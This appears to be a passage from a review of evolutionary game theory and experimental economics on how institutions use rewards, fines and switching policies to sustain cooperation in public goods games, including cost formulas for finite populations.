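The police in the previous experiment never ran short of money, since one payment of €0.50 was enough to fine four offenders €1 each. Ozono and colleagues studied a fund that could run out. They had 288 students play 15 rounds in groups of four. In each round, students received 20 tokens for a public goods game that multiplied the pot by 1.6, and another 9 that they could pay into a punishment fund. The fund took everything from the worst offender, then from the next worst, and so on until it ran out.

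In the first experiment, each token in the fund took one token from an offender. Groups contributed most to the public good when the fund first punished people who had not paid into it and then punished defectors. This kept the fund supplied because, as in the model of Sigmund and colleagues, anyone who stopped paying while the others continued would lose more in fines than they saved. When the fund punished defectors first, it used up its money on them, people stopped supporting it, and contributions to the public good were no higher than when it punished only defectors. In the second experiment, each token in the fund took three tokens from an offender. The order no longer mattered because the fund had enough money to punish both groups.

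A fund that punished only non-supporters collected plenty of money, but people contributed little to the public good and groups earned less than when the fund punished defectors first. Even the most successful rule in the first experiment did not raise earnings, because people kept paying into the fund after everyone was contributing. The unspent money could also tempt whoever runs the fund. In an earlier experiment by Ozono and other colleagues, some participants in charge of a fund punished only those who had not paid them.

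### Rewards and fines from a central body

If an outside body pays for enforcement, participants only have to decide how to respond. Bravo and Squazzoni (2013), in *Exit, Punishment and Rewards in Commons Dilemmas*, studied this with 144 people in groups of six, whose members changed every round. Cooperating cost 10 units and gave the other five members 20 units to share. The experimenters either fined each defector 5 or paid each cooperator 5, so defecting still paid better. In some sessions people could also stay out of the game. The table gives the share of decisions to cooperate over ten rounds:

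| | No incentive | Fine of 5 | Reward of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone must play | 15% | 55% | 32% |
| Players may stay out | 21% | 45% | 49% |

When everyone had to play, the fine worked better than the reward, although both changed the payoff gap by the same amount. When people could opt out, they did so in 15% of decisions under the fine and 2% under the reward, and the reward worked slightly better. Each condition was tested in a single session of 24 people, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

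*The dynamics of human behavior in the public goods game* (Dong, Zhang and Tao, 2016) analysed longer experiments with 792 people. Groups of four played 50 rounds, and in each round the institution chose one member to reward or fine on the basis of contributions. The reward or fine was about 20 units, the most a player could contribute in a round. Fines raised contributions significantly above those in groups without incentives, but rewards did not. A scheme that used both did best.

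To find out why, Dong and colleagues fitted an equation to each player's decisions:

next contribution = b₁ × own last contribution + b₂ × others' average + b₃ × reward received + b₄ × fine received

The averages of b₃ and b₄ were close to zero, so a typical reward or fine changed the next contribution by less than one unit. People contributed more after a fine, but those fined had usually contributed less than the rest of their group, and low contributors tended to move towards the average anyway. This tendency may partly explain why, in Fehr and Gächter's earlier experiment with fixed groups, low contributors gave more in the next round after 89% of punishments, by an average of 4.6 tokens.

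The fines still had an effect. In the groups with fines, b₁ was higher, which means people kept up their own contributions better from one round to the next. Dong and colleagues conclude that the possibility of a fine sustained cooperation, whether or not a player had just been fined. An institution may therefore not need to catch every defector.

Punishment raises cooperation slightly more than reward on average. *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange, 2011) combined 187 results from 76 papers. It measured each effect as the difference in average cooperation with and without the incentive, divided by the standard deviation. The average effect was 0.70 for punishment and 0.51 for reward, a difference that could be due to chance. In repeated games the two were nearly equal, at 0.87 and 0.81. The effect of punishment varied by country, from none in Russia to 1.27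 in Australia. *Institutions and Cooperation* (Jin, Spadaro and Balliet, 2024) compared sanctions with other features of social dilemmas, such as group size and the order in which people decide, and found that sanctions and communication raised cooperation most.

An institution can also pay people to punish others, but doing so undermined cooperation in a 950-person experiment reported in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (2025). One player received $20 and either kept it all or split it equally with a second player. A third player could then take $5 or $10 from the first, whether or not the first had shared, and in some versions earned a bonus for doing so. A likely reason for the result is that a paid punisher also gains from punishing someone who shared, so sharing offers less protection. Paying peer punishers did raise cooperation in the model of Nguyen and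 colleagues, but there they could punish only defectors.

### Responding to payoffs and copying success

The experiments support the assumption that incentives change behaviour, but people respond to more than the difference in payoff between cooperating and defecting. In Bravo and Squazzoni's experiment, a fine worth half the cost of cooperating raised cooperation from 15% to 55%, even though defectors still earned more. The models predict that defectors will eventually take over when they earn more. Cooperation declined over the ten rounds, so this might have happened in a longer game.

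The price of peer punishment matters less than the models imply. Balliet and colleagues found effects of 0.87 when one unit of spending took one unit from the person punished and 0.90 when it took four. In the experiments of Alsobay and colleagues, price was the least useful feature for predicting the outcome of punishment. Price did matter for Ozono and colleagues' fund, which could run out of money.

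The assumption that people copy whoever earns more has less support. When Fehr and Gächter introduced punishment after ten rounds without it, contributions jumped in the next round, before anyone could see which behaviour now paid best. Dong and colleagues found no significant evidence that people copied the highest earner in their group. Their equation has no term for other players' earnings, so it does not test copying directly. But in groups without incentives, low contributors always earn more than the others, so those who raised their contributions towards the average were moving towards people who had earned less.

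Copying may play a larger part when people choose between institutions. In the experiment of Gürerk and colleagues, participants could see the average earnings in both institutions before they chose, and most ended up in the one with higher earnings. But copying cannot explain why more than half of the participants in each of Lo Iacono and colleagues' seven laboratories chose sanctions in the first round, when they had no earnings to compare.

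Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the standard models correctly predict which incentives work best, even though people do not follow the rules of behaviour those models assume. The models may therefore be more reliable for ranking schemes than for estimating their cost, because the total cost also depends on how quickly people change their behaviour.

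## Rewarding, punishing, and switching from one to the other

An institution with a constant budget still has to decide whether to spend it on rewarding cooperators or punishing defectors. If each group of n players in a very large population gets a fixed pot of nu, where u is the budget per player, the pot's effect on cooperation depends on how many people already cooperate.

### How strong each incentive is

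If the pot goes on rewards, the institution leaves it untouched only when a group has no cooperators. That happens with probability (1 − x)^n when a fraction x of the population cooperates. The average payout per group is therefore nu(1 − (1 − x)^n), and the average group has nx cooperators to share it. Dividing the first by the second gives the earlier formula for the average reward per cooperator, which can also be written as a sum:

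u(1 − (1 − x)^n)/x = u[1 + (1 − x) + (1 − x)² + … + (1 − x)^(n−1)]

The sum in square brackets has n terms. When cooperators are rare, every term is close to 1 and a cooperator receives almost the whole pot, nu. When nearly everyone cooperates, all terms after the first are close to 0 and the reward falls to almost u.

The same reasoning gives the average fine per defector, with x and 1 − x changing places:

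u(1 − x^n)/(1 − x) = u[1 + x + x² + … + x^(n−1)]

A fine takes only u from each defector when nearly everyone defects, but it takes nu from a lone defector. Rewards are therefore n times as strong as fines when cooperators are rare, and this ratio reverses when defectors are rare. The two are equally strong when half the population cooperates.

*Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action* (Oliver, 1980) found the same turning point by comparing the total cost of rewards and punishments of a fixed size. Rewards cost less than punishments if fewer than half of the people cooperate, and more if over half do. Rewards therefore suit lobbying, where a few people's work can benefit everyone, while punishments suit strikes and vaccination campaigns, which need almost everyone. Oliver expected projects that need about half of a group to be the hardest to organise, because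 either incentive then has to reach many people. The argument does not apply to rewards that cost the same however many people enjoy them, such as a concert at a protest rally.

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether rewards or punishments work better, according to *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons* (2025). Differences in how many people cooperated at first could explain some of the conflict, at least where the participants shared a fixed budget.

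### Where a constant budget leads

Without incentives, a defector in a very large population earns

k = (n − r)c/n

more than a cooperator. (In the models of peer punishment, k stood for something else, the cost of imposing a fine.) Cooperation spreads whenever the reward or fine is worth more than k. Since both are worth between u and nu, neither has any lasting effect if u is below k/n, and either leads to full cooperation if u is above k.

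Between these limits, rewards help cooperators while they are rare but weaken as cooperators spread, until the reward is worth exactly k. The population settles at that mixture of cooperators and defectors wherever it starts. Fines in the same range become stronger as defectors become rarer, so there are two stable states. If enough people cooperate at the start, everyone ends up cooperating, and otherwise nobody does.

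With groups of five, r = 3 and c = 1, the defector's advantage k is 0.4 and k/n is 0.08. Solving the equations for several budgets gives the following outcomes if the population starts with at least a few cooperators and a few defectors.

| Budget per head u | Rewards only: final share of cooperators | Fines only: share of cooperators needed at the start | Rewards below one half, fines above |
|---|---|---|---|
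| 0.05 | 0% | Cooperation always dies out | 0% |
| 0.10 | 11% | 89% | 11%, or 100% from a start above 89% |
| 0.20 | 48% | 52% | 48%, or 100% from a start above 52% |
| 0.21 | 51% | 49% | 100% |
| 0.30 | 75% | 25% | 100% |
| 0.50 | 100% | Any | 100% |

With fines, maintaining cooperation can cost much less than establishing it. A budget of 0.10 protects a population of cooperators against a few defectors, but it cannot restore cooperation once only 80% cooperate. With rewards, the same budget produces some cooperation even when almost no one cooperates at first, but most people continue to defect.

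### First carrot, then stick

The last column of the table shows the policy that Chen and colleagues call "first carrot, then stick". They asked how an institution should divide its pot between rewards and fines. If it spends a share w on rewards, the total effect on the payoff gap is

w × (effect of rewards only) + (1 − w) × (effect of fines only).

This is a weighted average of the two effects, so splitting the budget never works better than spending all of it on whichever incentive is stronger at the time. If rewards and fines are equally efficient, the institution should reward cooperators until half the population cooperates and then fine defectors. The switching point does not depend on the size of the budget or on r.

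Under this policy, the incentives are weakest when exactly half the population cooperates. In groups of five, a reward or fine is then worth 1.9375u, where u is the budget per head. This must exceed 0.4, so the institution needs a budget of about 0.21 per head, whereas using either incentive alone requires a budget above 0.4. At 0.21, rewards alone would raise cooperation to 51%, which is enough for fines to work, since fines alone can bring the population from 49% to full cooperation.

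For groups of n, the value at the halfway point is u(2 − 2^(1−n)), which approaches 2u as n grows. Switching can therefore cut the necessary budget by almost half, but no more. The timing does not have to be exact. In the example, an institution that switches at 30% or 70% instead of 50% needs a budget of about 0.28, still well below 0.4.

If a unit spent on fines hurts a defector more than a unit spent on rewards helps a cooperator, the institution should switch from rewards to fines earlier. When fines are 1.5 times as efficient as rewards, the calculated switch point is about 38% cooperation and the necessary budget is about 0.17. In groups of five, an institution should skip rewards only if fines are at least five times as efficient.

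Switching also reduces total spending. An institution that keeps the pot when a group has nobody to reward or punish spends little on rewards while cooperators are rare, and little on fines while defectors are rare. Suppose the budget is 0.5 per head, enough for either incentive to succeed alone. According to the equations, raising cooperation from 1% to 99% costs about 76 units per group with either incentive alone, but about 10 with switching. One unit is the amount a cooperator contributes to the public good. Rewards alone use most of the money in the second half of the transition, when there are many cooperators to pay and the remaining defectors respond only slowly to the small reward. Fines alone use most of it in the first half.

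Chen and colleagues compared total costs for a population of 10,000 over a wide range of budgets and values of r. Establishing cooperation from a single cooperator cost about as much with fines as with rewards, and substantially less with switching. Restoring full cooperation after a single defector appeared cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much with rewards as with fines or switching, and the difference grew in proportion to population size. If 10,000 people form 2,000 groups of five, the institution has to pay rewards in all 2,000 groups but impose a fine in only one.

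These calculations keep u constant. Wang and colleagues let it vary as cooperation spreads, which can lower the cost further. *Cost optimisation of hybrid institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations* (2023) covers mixed schemes in finite populations.

#### Switching among neighbours

Chen and colleagues also simulated the policy on a grid of 100 by 100 players, who played with their four nearest neighbours and copied them. The institution looked at each neighbourhood separately, so it could fine defectors in one place while rewarding cooperators in another.

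With r = 2 and a budget of 0.22, rewards alone produced small clusters of cooperators all over the grid, with defectors scattered among them. Switching produced the same pattern at first, but once cooperators were common in a neighbourhood, the institution began to fine the defectors there. The clusters then grew into solid blocks and took over the grid. In a population where everyone meets everyone, the equations give a minimum budget of about 0.31 for the same game. Responding to local conditions probably explains part of the difference, since Chen and colleagues found that the policy established cooperation more easily when the institution used local figures instead of the population average.

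They also tried a gradual scheme in which the share of the pot spent on rewards equalled the share of people who cooperated. It cost more than switching and worked under fewer conditions. This was a weak test of gradual schemes, because this one spends almost everything on fines when cooperators are rare and almost everything on rewards when they are common, the reverse of the best policy according to the equations. But where everyone meets everyone, the weighted average above shows that no gradual scheme can beat switching.

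Switching was still better after other changes to the model, including allowing the players and the institution to make mistakes. Making everyone pay an equal share of the budget had no effect, because an equal charge doesn't change the difference between a cooperator's payoff and a defector's.

#### What people do instead

In experiments where people can both reward and punish, they also tend to start with rewards and move to punishment. But Chen and colleagues point out that people switch when contributions are falling, whereas the best policy in the model is to switch when cooperation is rising. In one experiment they cite, team leaders were more likely to switch to punishment after meeting many members who contributed nothing. In others, punishment was better than reward at preventing people from contributing nothing, whereas in the model reward is better. Chen and colleagues leave open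 whether people are wrong to punish when defection is widespread, or whether it makes sense under conditions that the model leaves out.

One such condition may be that each person in these experiments had a separate budget. A fine does not necessarily get smaller when many players deserve one, so the main disadvantage of fining a population of defectors disappears. People may also respond to the threat of a fine before seeing how it affects anyone's payoff, as they did in Fehr and Gächter's experiment.

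According to Oliver, when almost everyone receives a reward, people come to see it as a normal benefit of membership, and those who lose it feel punished. An institution that stops paying cooperators in the second stage of the policy might therefore anger the people it has just persuaded to cooperate, even though the model predicts that they will go on cooperating. Oliver adds that people angry about a fine may retaliate or become less willing to help the group later.

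Enforcement may also lapse. If a public good needs only 90% of people to cooperate and more than that already do, an institution gains nothing immediately from pursuing the rest. Once it stops, more people defect until enforcement is worth its cost again. Oliver argues that this cycle often occurs in law enforcement and in the vaccination of schoolchildren. In Chen and colleagues' model, by contrast, the institution fines defectors just as readily when few remain.

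### Letting people stay out

Fines alone need a large budget to get a population out of universal defection. Sasaki, Brännström and colleagues found in *The take-it-or-leave-it option allows small penalties to overcome social dilemmas* (2012) that people can escape it on their own if they are free to leave the game. In their model, people pay an entry fee to take part, and those who stay out pay and earn nothing. The fee has the same role as the outside income in the earlier models of voluntary participation, because in both cases people give something up by joining.

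The institution sets aside u for each participant and spends the total on either rewards or fines. As in the model of Sigmund and colleagues, contributions benefit only the other participants, so a cooperator gives up the full c. The limits k/n and k from the compulsory game therefore become c/n and c. *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Institutional Incentives and Optional Participation* (Sasaki, 2013) works out all the possible outcomes of this model and illustrates them with groups of five, r = 3, c = 1 and a fee of 0.5. With these values, fines in a compulsory game lead to two stable outcomes when u is between 0.2 and 1.

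Suppose u is 0.25. A lone defector in a full group of cooperators saves a contribution of 1 but is fined the whole pot of 1.25, so cooperation is stable once everyone cooperates. If everyone defects, each person is fined only 0.25, and contributing 1 to avoid that fine would leave them worse off. In the model, when participation is compulsory, cooperation survives only if about 89% of people cooperate at the start.

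When participation is optional, universal defection leads to the cycle described earlier. Each defector loses 0.75 to the fee and the fine, so people leave. The groups that still form are small. If two cooperators meet in one, each receives 3 from the other's contribution and pays 1 to contribute and 0.5 to enter, for a net gain of 1.5, so cooperators spread.

Without fines, defectors would then return. Fines can stop the cycle when nearly everyone is cooperating, but not necessarily the first time. The pot for a group of two is only 0.5, so a defector who meets a single cooperator still gains by defecting. But if chance brings back enough cooperators and few enough defectors, groups fill up before the defectors can take over, and the fine on a lone defector rises to 1.25. Otherwise, people leave again and the cycle repeats. Sasaki and colleagues warn that the process can take some time and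 involve violent swings between cooperating, defecting and staying out.

Everyone eventually cooperates whenever u is above c/n, which is 0.2 in this example. Fines in a compulsory game need a budget above 1 to guarantee the same result. The saving per head is greater in larger groups because the pot for a full group only has to exceed c, whatever the group's size, to make one defector lose more than c.

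Letting people stay out does little to make rewards more effective. Rewards already get some cooperation started among defectors, but they become too small when cooperators are common. The option to stay out does not change this, so full cooperation still requires a budget above 1.

The option to leave can eliminate the cooperation that a small reward would sustain. If participation is compulsory and the budget u is 0.25, rewards lead to a population with about 11% cooperators. The average participant then loses about 0.16 after paying the fee, so people leave if they can. By Sasaki's formula, people leave at budgets between 0.2 and about 0.28 in the example. At budgets between about 0.28 and 1, people take part, but some of them defect.

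Fines with optional participation also need a smaller budget than switching. They need 0.2, compared with about 0.52 for switching at one half in a compulsory game where cooperators give up the full c of 1. But a switching institution can raise cooperation steadily, while one that relies on people leaving may have to wait through several collapses. People also cannot opt out of every dilemma. For example, a farmer who refuses to join an agreement against stubble burning still breathes the smoke.

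#### Charging participants for enforcement

The entry fee can also pay for the fines. Sasaki and colleagues considered a version in which each participant paid a charge u on top of the original fee. The charge had little effect on the outcome as long as taking part remained worthwhile. With an original fee of 0.5, participants in a group of cooperators earn 1.5 before paying for enforcement, so a charge of 0.2 or slightly more leaves them with 1.3 or slightly less.

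The charge also prevents second-order free riding, because nobody can enjoy the public good without paying for enforcement. A punishment pool has to fine cooperators who do not contribute to it, while this institution turns away anyone who does not pay. But it must already have the power to exclude people, and the model does not include the source of that power.

The results do not depend on dividing the fine equally among defectors. Sasaki and colleagues found the same pattern when the institution punished only one defector, as in the old navy, where the slowest sailor was likely to be beaten. They also found it when each case took up some of the institution's time. In both versions, a defector can expect a smaller punishment when there are many others.

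#### An experiment with free exit

Bravo and Squazzoni expected that letting participants stay out would raise cooperation under fines and make little difference under rewards. In their experiment, it instead lowered cooperation under fines and raised it under rewards. They were right about part of the mechanism, because the participants who had cooperated least in the introductory rounds were the most likely to leave when they faced fines.

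The experiment did not test the model closely, however. The fine was always half of what a defector saved, no matter how many others defected, so full cooperation would not have been stable whether or not people could leave. In the model of Sasaki and colleagues, the fine grows as defectors become rarer, until defecting no longer pays. Bravo and Squazzoni also suggest that the constant incentives may explain why their results differed from the model's predictions. They charged no entry fee, so defectors had no reason to stay out under rewards. Yet the option to stay out raised cooperation most under rewards, where hardly anyone used it. Bravo and Squazzoni think that combining rewards with free choice led participants to expect more cooperation from one another.

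## The smallest effective payment and its expected total cost in a finite population

The institutions in the previous section had a fixed budget, so their incentives weakened as the number of targets grew. An institution can instead fix the payment θ per target and let its total spending vary. If random switches keep bringing defectors back, as they do in the finite-population model, the institution needs to know the smallest θ that works and the expected total cost. Duong and Han derived formulas for both.

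### The minimum payment

When mutation is rare, the share of time that everyone cooperates depends only on how likely a lone cooperator is to take over compared with a lone defector. If the cooperator is 99 times as likely to do so, the population cooperates 99% of the time. Dividing the earlier formula for a lone cooperator's chance of taking over by the one for a lone defector leaves

ratio = e^(β(N−1)(δ+θ)).

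In each of the N − 1 mixed states, which have from 1 to N − 1 cooperators, the odds of gaining a cooperator rather than losing one are e^(β(δ+θ)). The factor N − 1 appears because these odds are multiplied across all the mixed states.

For everyone to cooperate at least a share ω of the time, the ratio must be at least ω/(1 − ω). Taking logarithms gives the minimum payment:

θ₀ = ln(ω/(1 − ω)) / ((N − 1)β) − δ.

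The second term, −δ, is the amount that cancels the defectors' advantage. Paying exactly this much produces cooperation half of the time. The first term is the margin needed for a higher target. In the reference case, with N = 100, b = 2 and c = 1, the formula gives these payments:

| Target share of time ω | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 90% | 3.24 | 1.24 | 1.04 |
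| 99% | 5.66 | 1.48 | 1.07 |
| 99.9% | 8.00 | 1.72 | 1.09 |

When selection is weak, people often copy a neighbour who is doing worse, so the institution has to make cooperators much better off than defectors to get the same result. An institution that misjudges β can miss its target by a wide margin. If it pays 1.48 because it believes β is 0.1, but β is 0.01, the population cooperates only 61% of the time.

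When selection is strong, underestimating the payoff gap by a tenth can ruin the scheme. At β = 1, a payment of 1.07 produces cooperation 99% of the time, while a payment of 0.97 produces it only 1% of the time. The institution therefore needs an accurate estimate of the gap.

Larger populations need smaller payments because a slight advantage accumulates over more steps. With β = 0.1 and a target of 99%, the minimum payment is 6.33 in a population of 10 and 1.05 in a population of 1,000. The minimum also depends on the dilemma. With 100 players, it is 0.89 in the public goods game with groups of five and r = 3, compared with 1.48 in the game above.

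These figures assume an efficiency a of 1. For other values of a, the institution spends θ₀/a on each target. Duong and colleagues show that the formula still holds in games where the payoff gap varies with the number of cooperators, if δ is replaced by the average gap over the mixed states.

### Adding up the cost

The total cost depends on the payment per target, the number of targets and how long the payments continue. Duong and Han add up the spending over one episode, which begins when one person in a uniform population switches behaviour and ends when the population is uniform again, whether the new behaviour has spread to everyone or died out.

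Time in the model passes in updates, in each of which one person compares payoffs with another and may copy them. With i cooperators, the institution pays iθ in rewards or (N − i)θ in fines at every update. If v(i) is the expected number of updates that the population spends with i cooperators during an episode, the expected totals are

rewards: θ × [1 × v(1) + 2 × v(2) + … + (N − 1) × v(N − 1)]

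fines: θ × [(N − 1) × v(1) + (N − 2) × v(2) + … + 1 × v(N − 1)].

To find v(i), Duong and Han treat the process as a Markov chain, in which the chance of each next step depends only on the current number of cooperators. They assume that half of all episodes start with a lone cooperator and half with a lone defector. With u = e^(β(δ+θ)), their results give

v(i) = N²/(i(N − i)) × (1 + u)(u^(N−1) − u^(i−1) + u^i − 1) / (2(u^N − 1)).

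The first factor is the average wait before the number of cooperators changes. An update can change that number only if the two people behave differently, which is unlikely when one behaviour is rare. With 50 cooperators out of 100, the average wait is 4 updates, and with 99 it is about 101. The second factor is the expected number of separate visits to that state, which approaches 1 as selection becomes very weak.

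The long waits near the ends are expensive for an institution that pays rewards. Under very weak selection, the average episode includes about 101 updates with exactly one defector left. Rewarding the 99 cooperators during those updates costs about 10,000θ, nearly a fifth of the total for all 99 mixed states. Fining the one defector instead would cost about 101θ.

The totals reduce to simple expressions when selection is very weak or very strong. In the table below, H is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N − 1), which is about 5.18 when N is 100.

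| | Rewards | Fines |
|---|---|---|
| β close to 0 | N²θH | N²θH |
| β very large, θ below −δ | ½N²θ(H + 1/(N − 1)) | ½N²θ(H + 1) |
| β very large, θ equal to −δ | N²θH | N²θH |
| β very large, θ above −δ | ½N²θ(H + 1) | ½N²θ(H + 1/(N − 1)) |

If selection is very strong and the incentive exceeds the defectors' advantage, every change is from defection to cooperation. Starting from a lone cooperator, the population therefore passes through each mixed state once, which costs N²θH with either instrument. A lone defector disappears at the first change. Until then, the institution pays N − 1 cooperators or fines one defector for N²/(N − 1) updates, which costs N²θ with rewards and N²θ/(N − 1) with fines. Averaging the costs of these two cases gives the expressions in the last row of the table.

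In very large populations, the total cost grows roughly in proportion to N² ln N. Much of this growth comes from measuring time in individual updates. Doubling the population doubles both the number of people to pay at each update and the number of updates needed to give everyone one chance to reconsider. The cost per person over such a round grows only with ln N.

### Rewards against fines

Duong and Han prove that rewards cost less than fines of the same size θ when θ is below −δ, the same when θ equals −δ, and more when θ is above −δ. A payment above −δ gives cooperators the advantage, so while both cooperators and defectors are present, the population spends more of its time with few defectors to fine. A payment below −δ has the opposite effect.

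Since −δ is also the payment that produces cooperation half of the time, an institution that pays the minimum should use rewards for a cooperation target below 50% and fines for one above it. Oliver, and Chen and colleagues, found the same turning point using other measures of cost, but here it applies to the target, not to the number of people currently cooperating.

The difference in cost is small. Duong and Han do not work out totals for the reference case with a target of 99%, but their formulas give the following costs per episode at the minimum payment:

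| Selection intensity β | Payment θ₀ | Rewards | Fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.66 | 295,000 | 287,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.48 | 77,000 | 75,000 |
| 1 | 1.07 | 55,000 | 54,000 |

Rewards cost about 2.6% more than fines in every row. This percentage is constant because the visits v(i) depend on selection and payment only through u, and the target alone determines u when the institution pays the minimum. The total cost is then a constant multiple of the payment, about 52,000θ₀ for rewards and 51,000θ₀ for fines. Even with very strong selection and a payment above −δ, rewards cost only about 19% more than fines.

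The totals are large compared with the cost of cooperating, which is 1, because the institution pays at every update and an episode lasts about 1,030 updates on average. If it paid only once every 100 updates, by which time each person has had one chance on average to reconsider, it would spend about 770 on rewards at β = 0.1. That is 7.70 per member of the population, or about five payments each.

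### When a larger payment costs less

Duong and Han found that the smallest payment that meets the target is the cheapest only up to a threshold of selection intensity, β*. Above this threshold, the total cost rises with θ, then falls over some range, and then rises again, so the institution may save money by making each payment larger than the minimum.

The threshold exists because a larger payment also shortens episodes. When the payment θ is near −δ, neither behaviour has much of an advantage, so the number of cooperators drifts up and down and the population passes through the same mixed states repeatedly. With a higher payment, the number of cooperators tends to rise. A small increase in θ barely shortens the episode if selection is weak, but if selection is strong, it can shorten the episode enough to lower the total cost.

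Duong and Han's smallest example is a population of three with b = 1.8 and c = 1, where the payoff gap is −1.9 and β* is about 5.75. With β set at 10, the smallest payment that sustains cooperation 70% of the time is 1.94, and rewards cost 26.45 per episode. Raising the payment to 2.16 lowers the cost to 25.61 and, by the formula for the ratio, raises cooperation to about 99.5%.

An earlier version of the paper, Duong and Han (2021), in *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives in finite populations*, writes out the cost of rewards for three players:

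(9θ/4) × [5 + (4u − 1)/(1 + u + u²)], with u = e^(β(δ+θ)).

Moving from the minimum to the larger payment raises θ by 11% but also raises u from 1.5 to more than 13. The expression in square brackets falls by 13%, so the product of θ and that expression falls by about 3%.

With a target of 25%, the minimum payment of 1.845 costs 23.60 and remains the cheapest choice. With a target of 99.9999%, the minimum is 2.59, which is above 2.16, so the institution should again pay the minimum. To find the best payment in general, one computes θ₀ and β*. If β is below β*, the best payment is θ₀. Otherwise, one finds the payment at which the cost stops falling. If that payment is larger than θ₀, one compares the total costs of the two, and if not, the best payment is again θ₀. Duong and Han prove that the cost rises, falls and rises again in this way for populations up to some size, which their numerical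 checks put at 100 or more. They conjecture that it does so for every size.

The threshold is lower in larger populations. It is about 3.04 for 50 players with the same b and c, and the formulas give about 2.9 for rewards in the reference case. In the cost table above, β is at most 1, so the minimum payments there are the cheapest for rewards.

At β = 10, the reference population could save much more than the population of three by paying above the minimum. The minimum payment for 99% cooperation is 1.025, which costs about 53,000 per episode, while a payment of 1.25 costs about 42,000. Under strong selection, an institution can therefore pay more than the minimum, in case it has misjudged the payoff gap, and still spend less in total.

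### Using whichever instrument is cheaper

An institution that can see how many people cooperate can switch between rewards and fines. *Cost optimisation of hybrid institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations* studies a scheme in which the institution, at every update, either rewards all the cooperators or fines all the defectors, whichever costs less. When rewards and fines are equally efficient, it rewards cooperators while they are the minority and switches to fines once defectors are the minority.

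The hybrid scheme resembles the switching policy of Chen and colleagues, but it works for a different reason. With a fixed pot, switching makes the incentive stronger. Here a reward and a fine of θ change the payoff gap by the same amount, so the hybrid scheme affects behaviour exactly as either instrument alone would and needs the same minimum payment. Only the total cost changes, and it is never higher than with rewards alone or fines alone.

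In the reference case with β = 0.1 and a payment of 1.48, the formulas give a total cost of about 20,000 per episode for the hybrid scheme, compared with 77,000 for rewards alone and 75,000 for fines alone. The hybrid scheme avoids the most expensive situations, in which the institution pays 99 cooperators while it waits for the last defector to change, or fines 99 defectors while it waits for the first cooperator to be copied. Its total cost grows in proportion to N² instead of N² ln N, so the saving increases with population size. Under very weak selection, rewards or fines alone cost nearly four times as much as the hybrid scheme for 100 people, and about seven times as much for 10,000.

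If a unit spent on fines changes payoffs more than a unit spent on rewards, the institution should switch from rewards to fines at a lower level of cooperation. When fines are 1.5 times as efficient, the two cost the same at 40% cooperation. The institution should use one instrument in every mixed state only if it is at least N − 1 times as efficient as the other. The hybrid scheme also has a threshold β*, above which a larger payment can lower the expected total cost. For a population of three with b = 2 and c = 1, β* is 3.67.

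An institution could also save money by paying nothing in some states. *Cost optimisation of individual-based institutional reward incentives for promoting cooperation* analyses rewards that stop once there are more than t cooperators. The minimum payment must then be (N − 1)/t times as large as when rewards never stop. When t = 1, only a lone cooperator gets a reward, and the expected total cost always rises with the payment, so the minimum payment is the cheapest.

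### The cost of a population that already cooperates

Two assumptions behind these totals make rewards look cheaper relative to fines than they would be in the long run. One is that episodes start equally often from all-cooperator and all-defector populations. If the scheme works, the population cooperates 99% of the time, so 99% of new episodes begin with a lone defector among cooperators. The 2023 paper on hybrid schemes acknowledges this and gives the correct long-run weights, but uses equal weights to simplify the analysis.

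Duong and colleagues later used the long-run weights. With very strong selection and a payment above −δ, rewards then cost N²θ per episode, because in almost every episode a lone defector disappears while the institution pays everyone else. The same reasoning gives N²θ/(N − 1) for fines, which is 99 times less in a population of 100. Their simulations also show a range in which a larger payment lowers the total, so this range does not depend on the equal weights.

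The weights also matter at moderate selection. For the reference case with β = 0.1 and a payment of 1.48, applying the long-run weights to the formulas raises the cost of rewards from 77,000 to about 93,000 per episode and lowers the cost of fines from 75,000 to about 9,700, which makes rewards almost ten times as expensive as fines.

The other assumption matters even more. The sums run from one cooperator to N − 1, so they leave out the time when everyone cooperates. During that time, an institution that rewards all cooperators still pays N people at every update, even though there is nobody left to convert. In the reference case, this costs 100 × 1.48, or about 148 per update. After about 520 updates, these payments add up to more than the 77,000 that the formula gives for an entire episode.

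The wait between episodes must be far longer than that, because the model assumes rare mutation and an episode lasts about 1,000 updates. If a random switch occurs once every 10,000 updates, rewarding everyone during one such wait costs about 1.5 million. Fines cost nothing while everyone cooperates, but an institution that fines every defector spends 148 per update when everyone defects, which is 1% of the time. The hybrid scheme costs nothing in either uniform state, because it has no defectors to fine when everyone cooperates and no cooperators to reward when everyone defects.

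The following table combines these costs for the reference case, with β = 0.1, a payment of 1.48 and a wait of 10,000 updates. All figures are model calculations that use the long-run weights.

| | Rewards | Fines | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost of one wait | 1,470,000 | 15,000 | 0 |
| Average cost of one episode | 93,000 | 9,700 | 7,900 |
| Total | 1,560,000 | 25,000 | 7,900 |

Rewards now cost more than 60 times as much as fines, and the published sums include only about 6% of the cost of rewards. With rarer mutation, the waits are longer and the omitted part is larger. At a target of 99%, the standing cost of rewards is always 99 times that of fines.

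The omission is defensible for a temporary campaign. According to the 2023 paper, its results suit an intermediate timescale, long enough for one behaviour to take over but too short for the next mutation. A charity that pays people only until a practice is universal would spend roughly the amount the formula gives. A government that promises a permanent reward to everyone who cooperates would not, because it would keep paying after cooperation became universal.

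Later papers also count costs only while the population is mixed. The 2024 paper on individual rewards gives a formula for arbitrary mutation rates that includes the uniform states, but its simulations still stop counting once the population becomes uniform. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) counts only the mixed states and gives them equal starting weights.

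This does not affect the minimum payment θ₀, which depends only on the two fixation probabilities. The threshold β* for rewards is less reliable, because a larger payment shortens episodes but also raises the standing cost in proportion. In the reference case with β = 10, increasing the payment from 1.025 to 1.25 saves about 11,000 per episode under the equal weights but adds about 23 to the cost of every update while everyone cooperates, which cancels the saving after about 500 updates. An institution that keeps rewarding a fully cooperative population should therefore return to paying the minimum, plus any margin needed for errors in its estimates.

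## Paying only while cooperators are few

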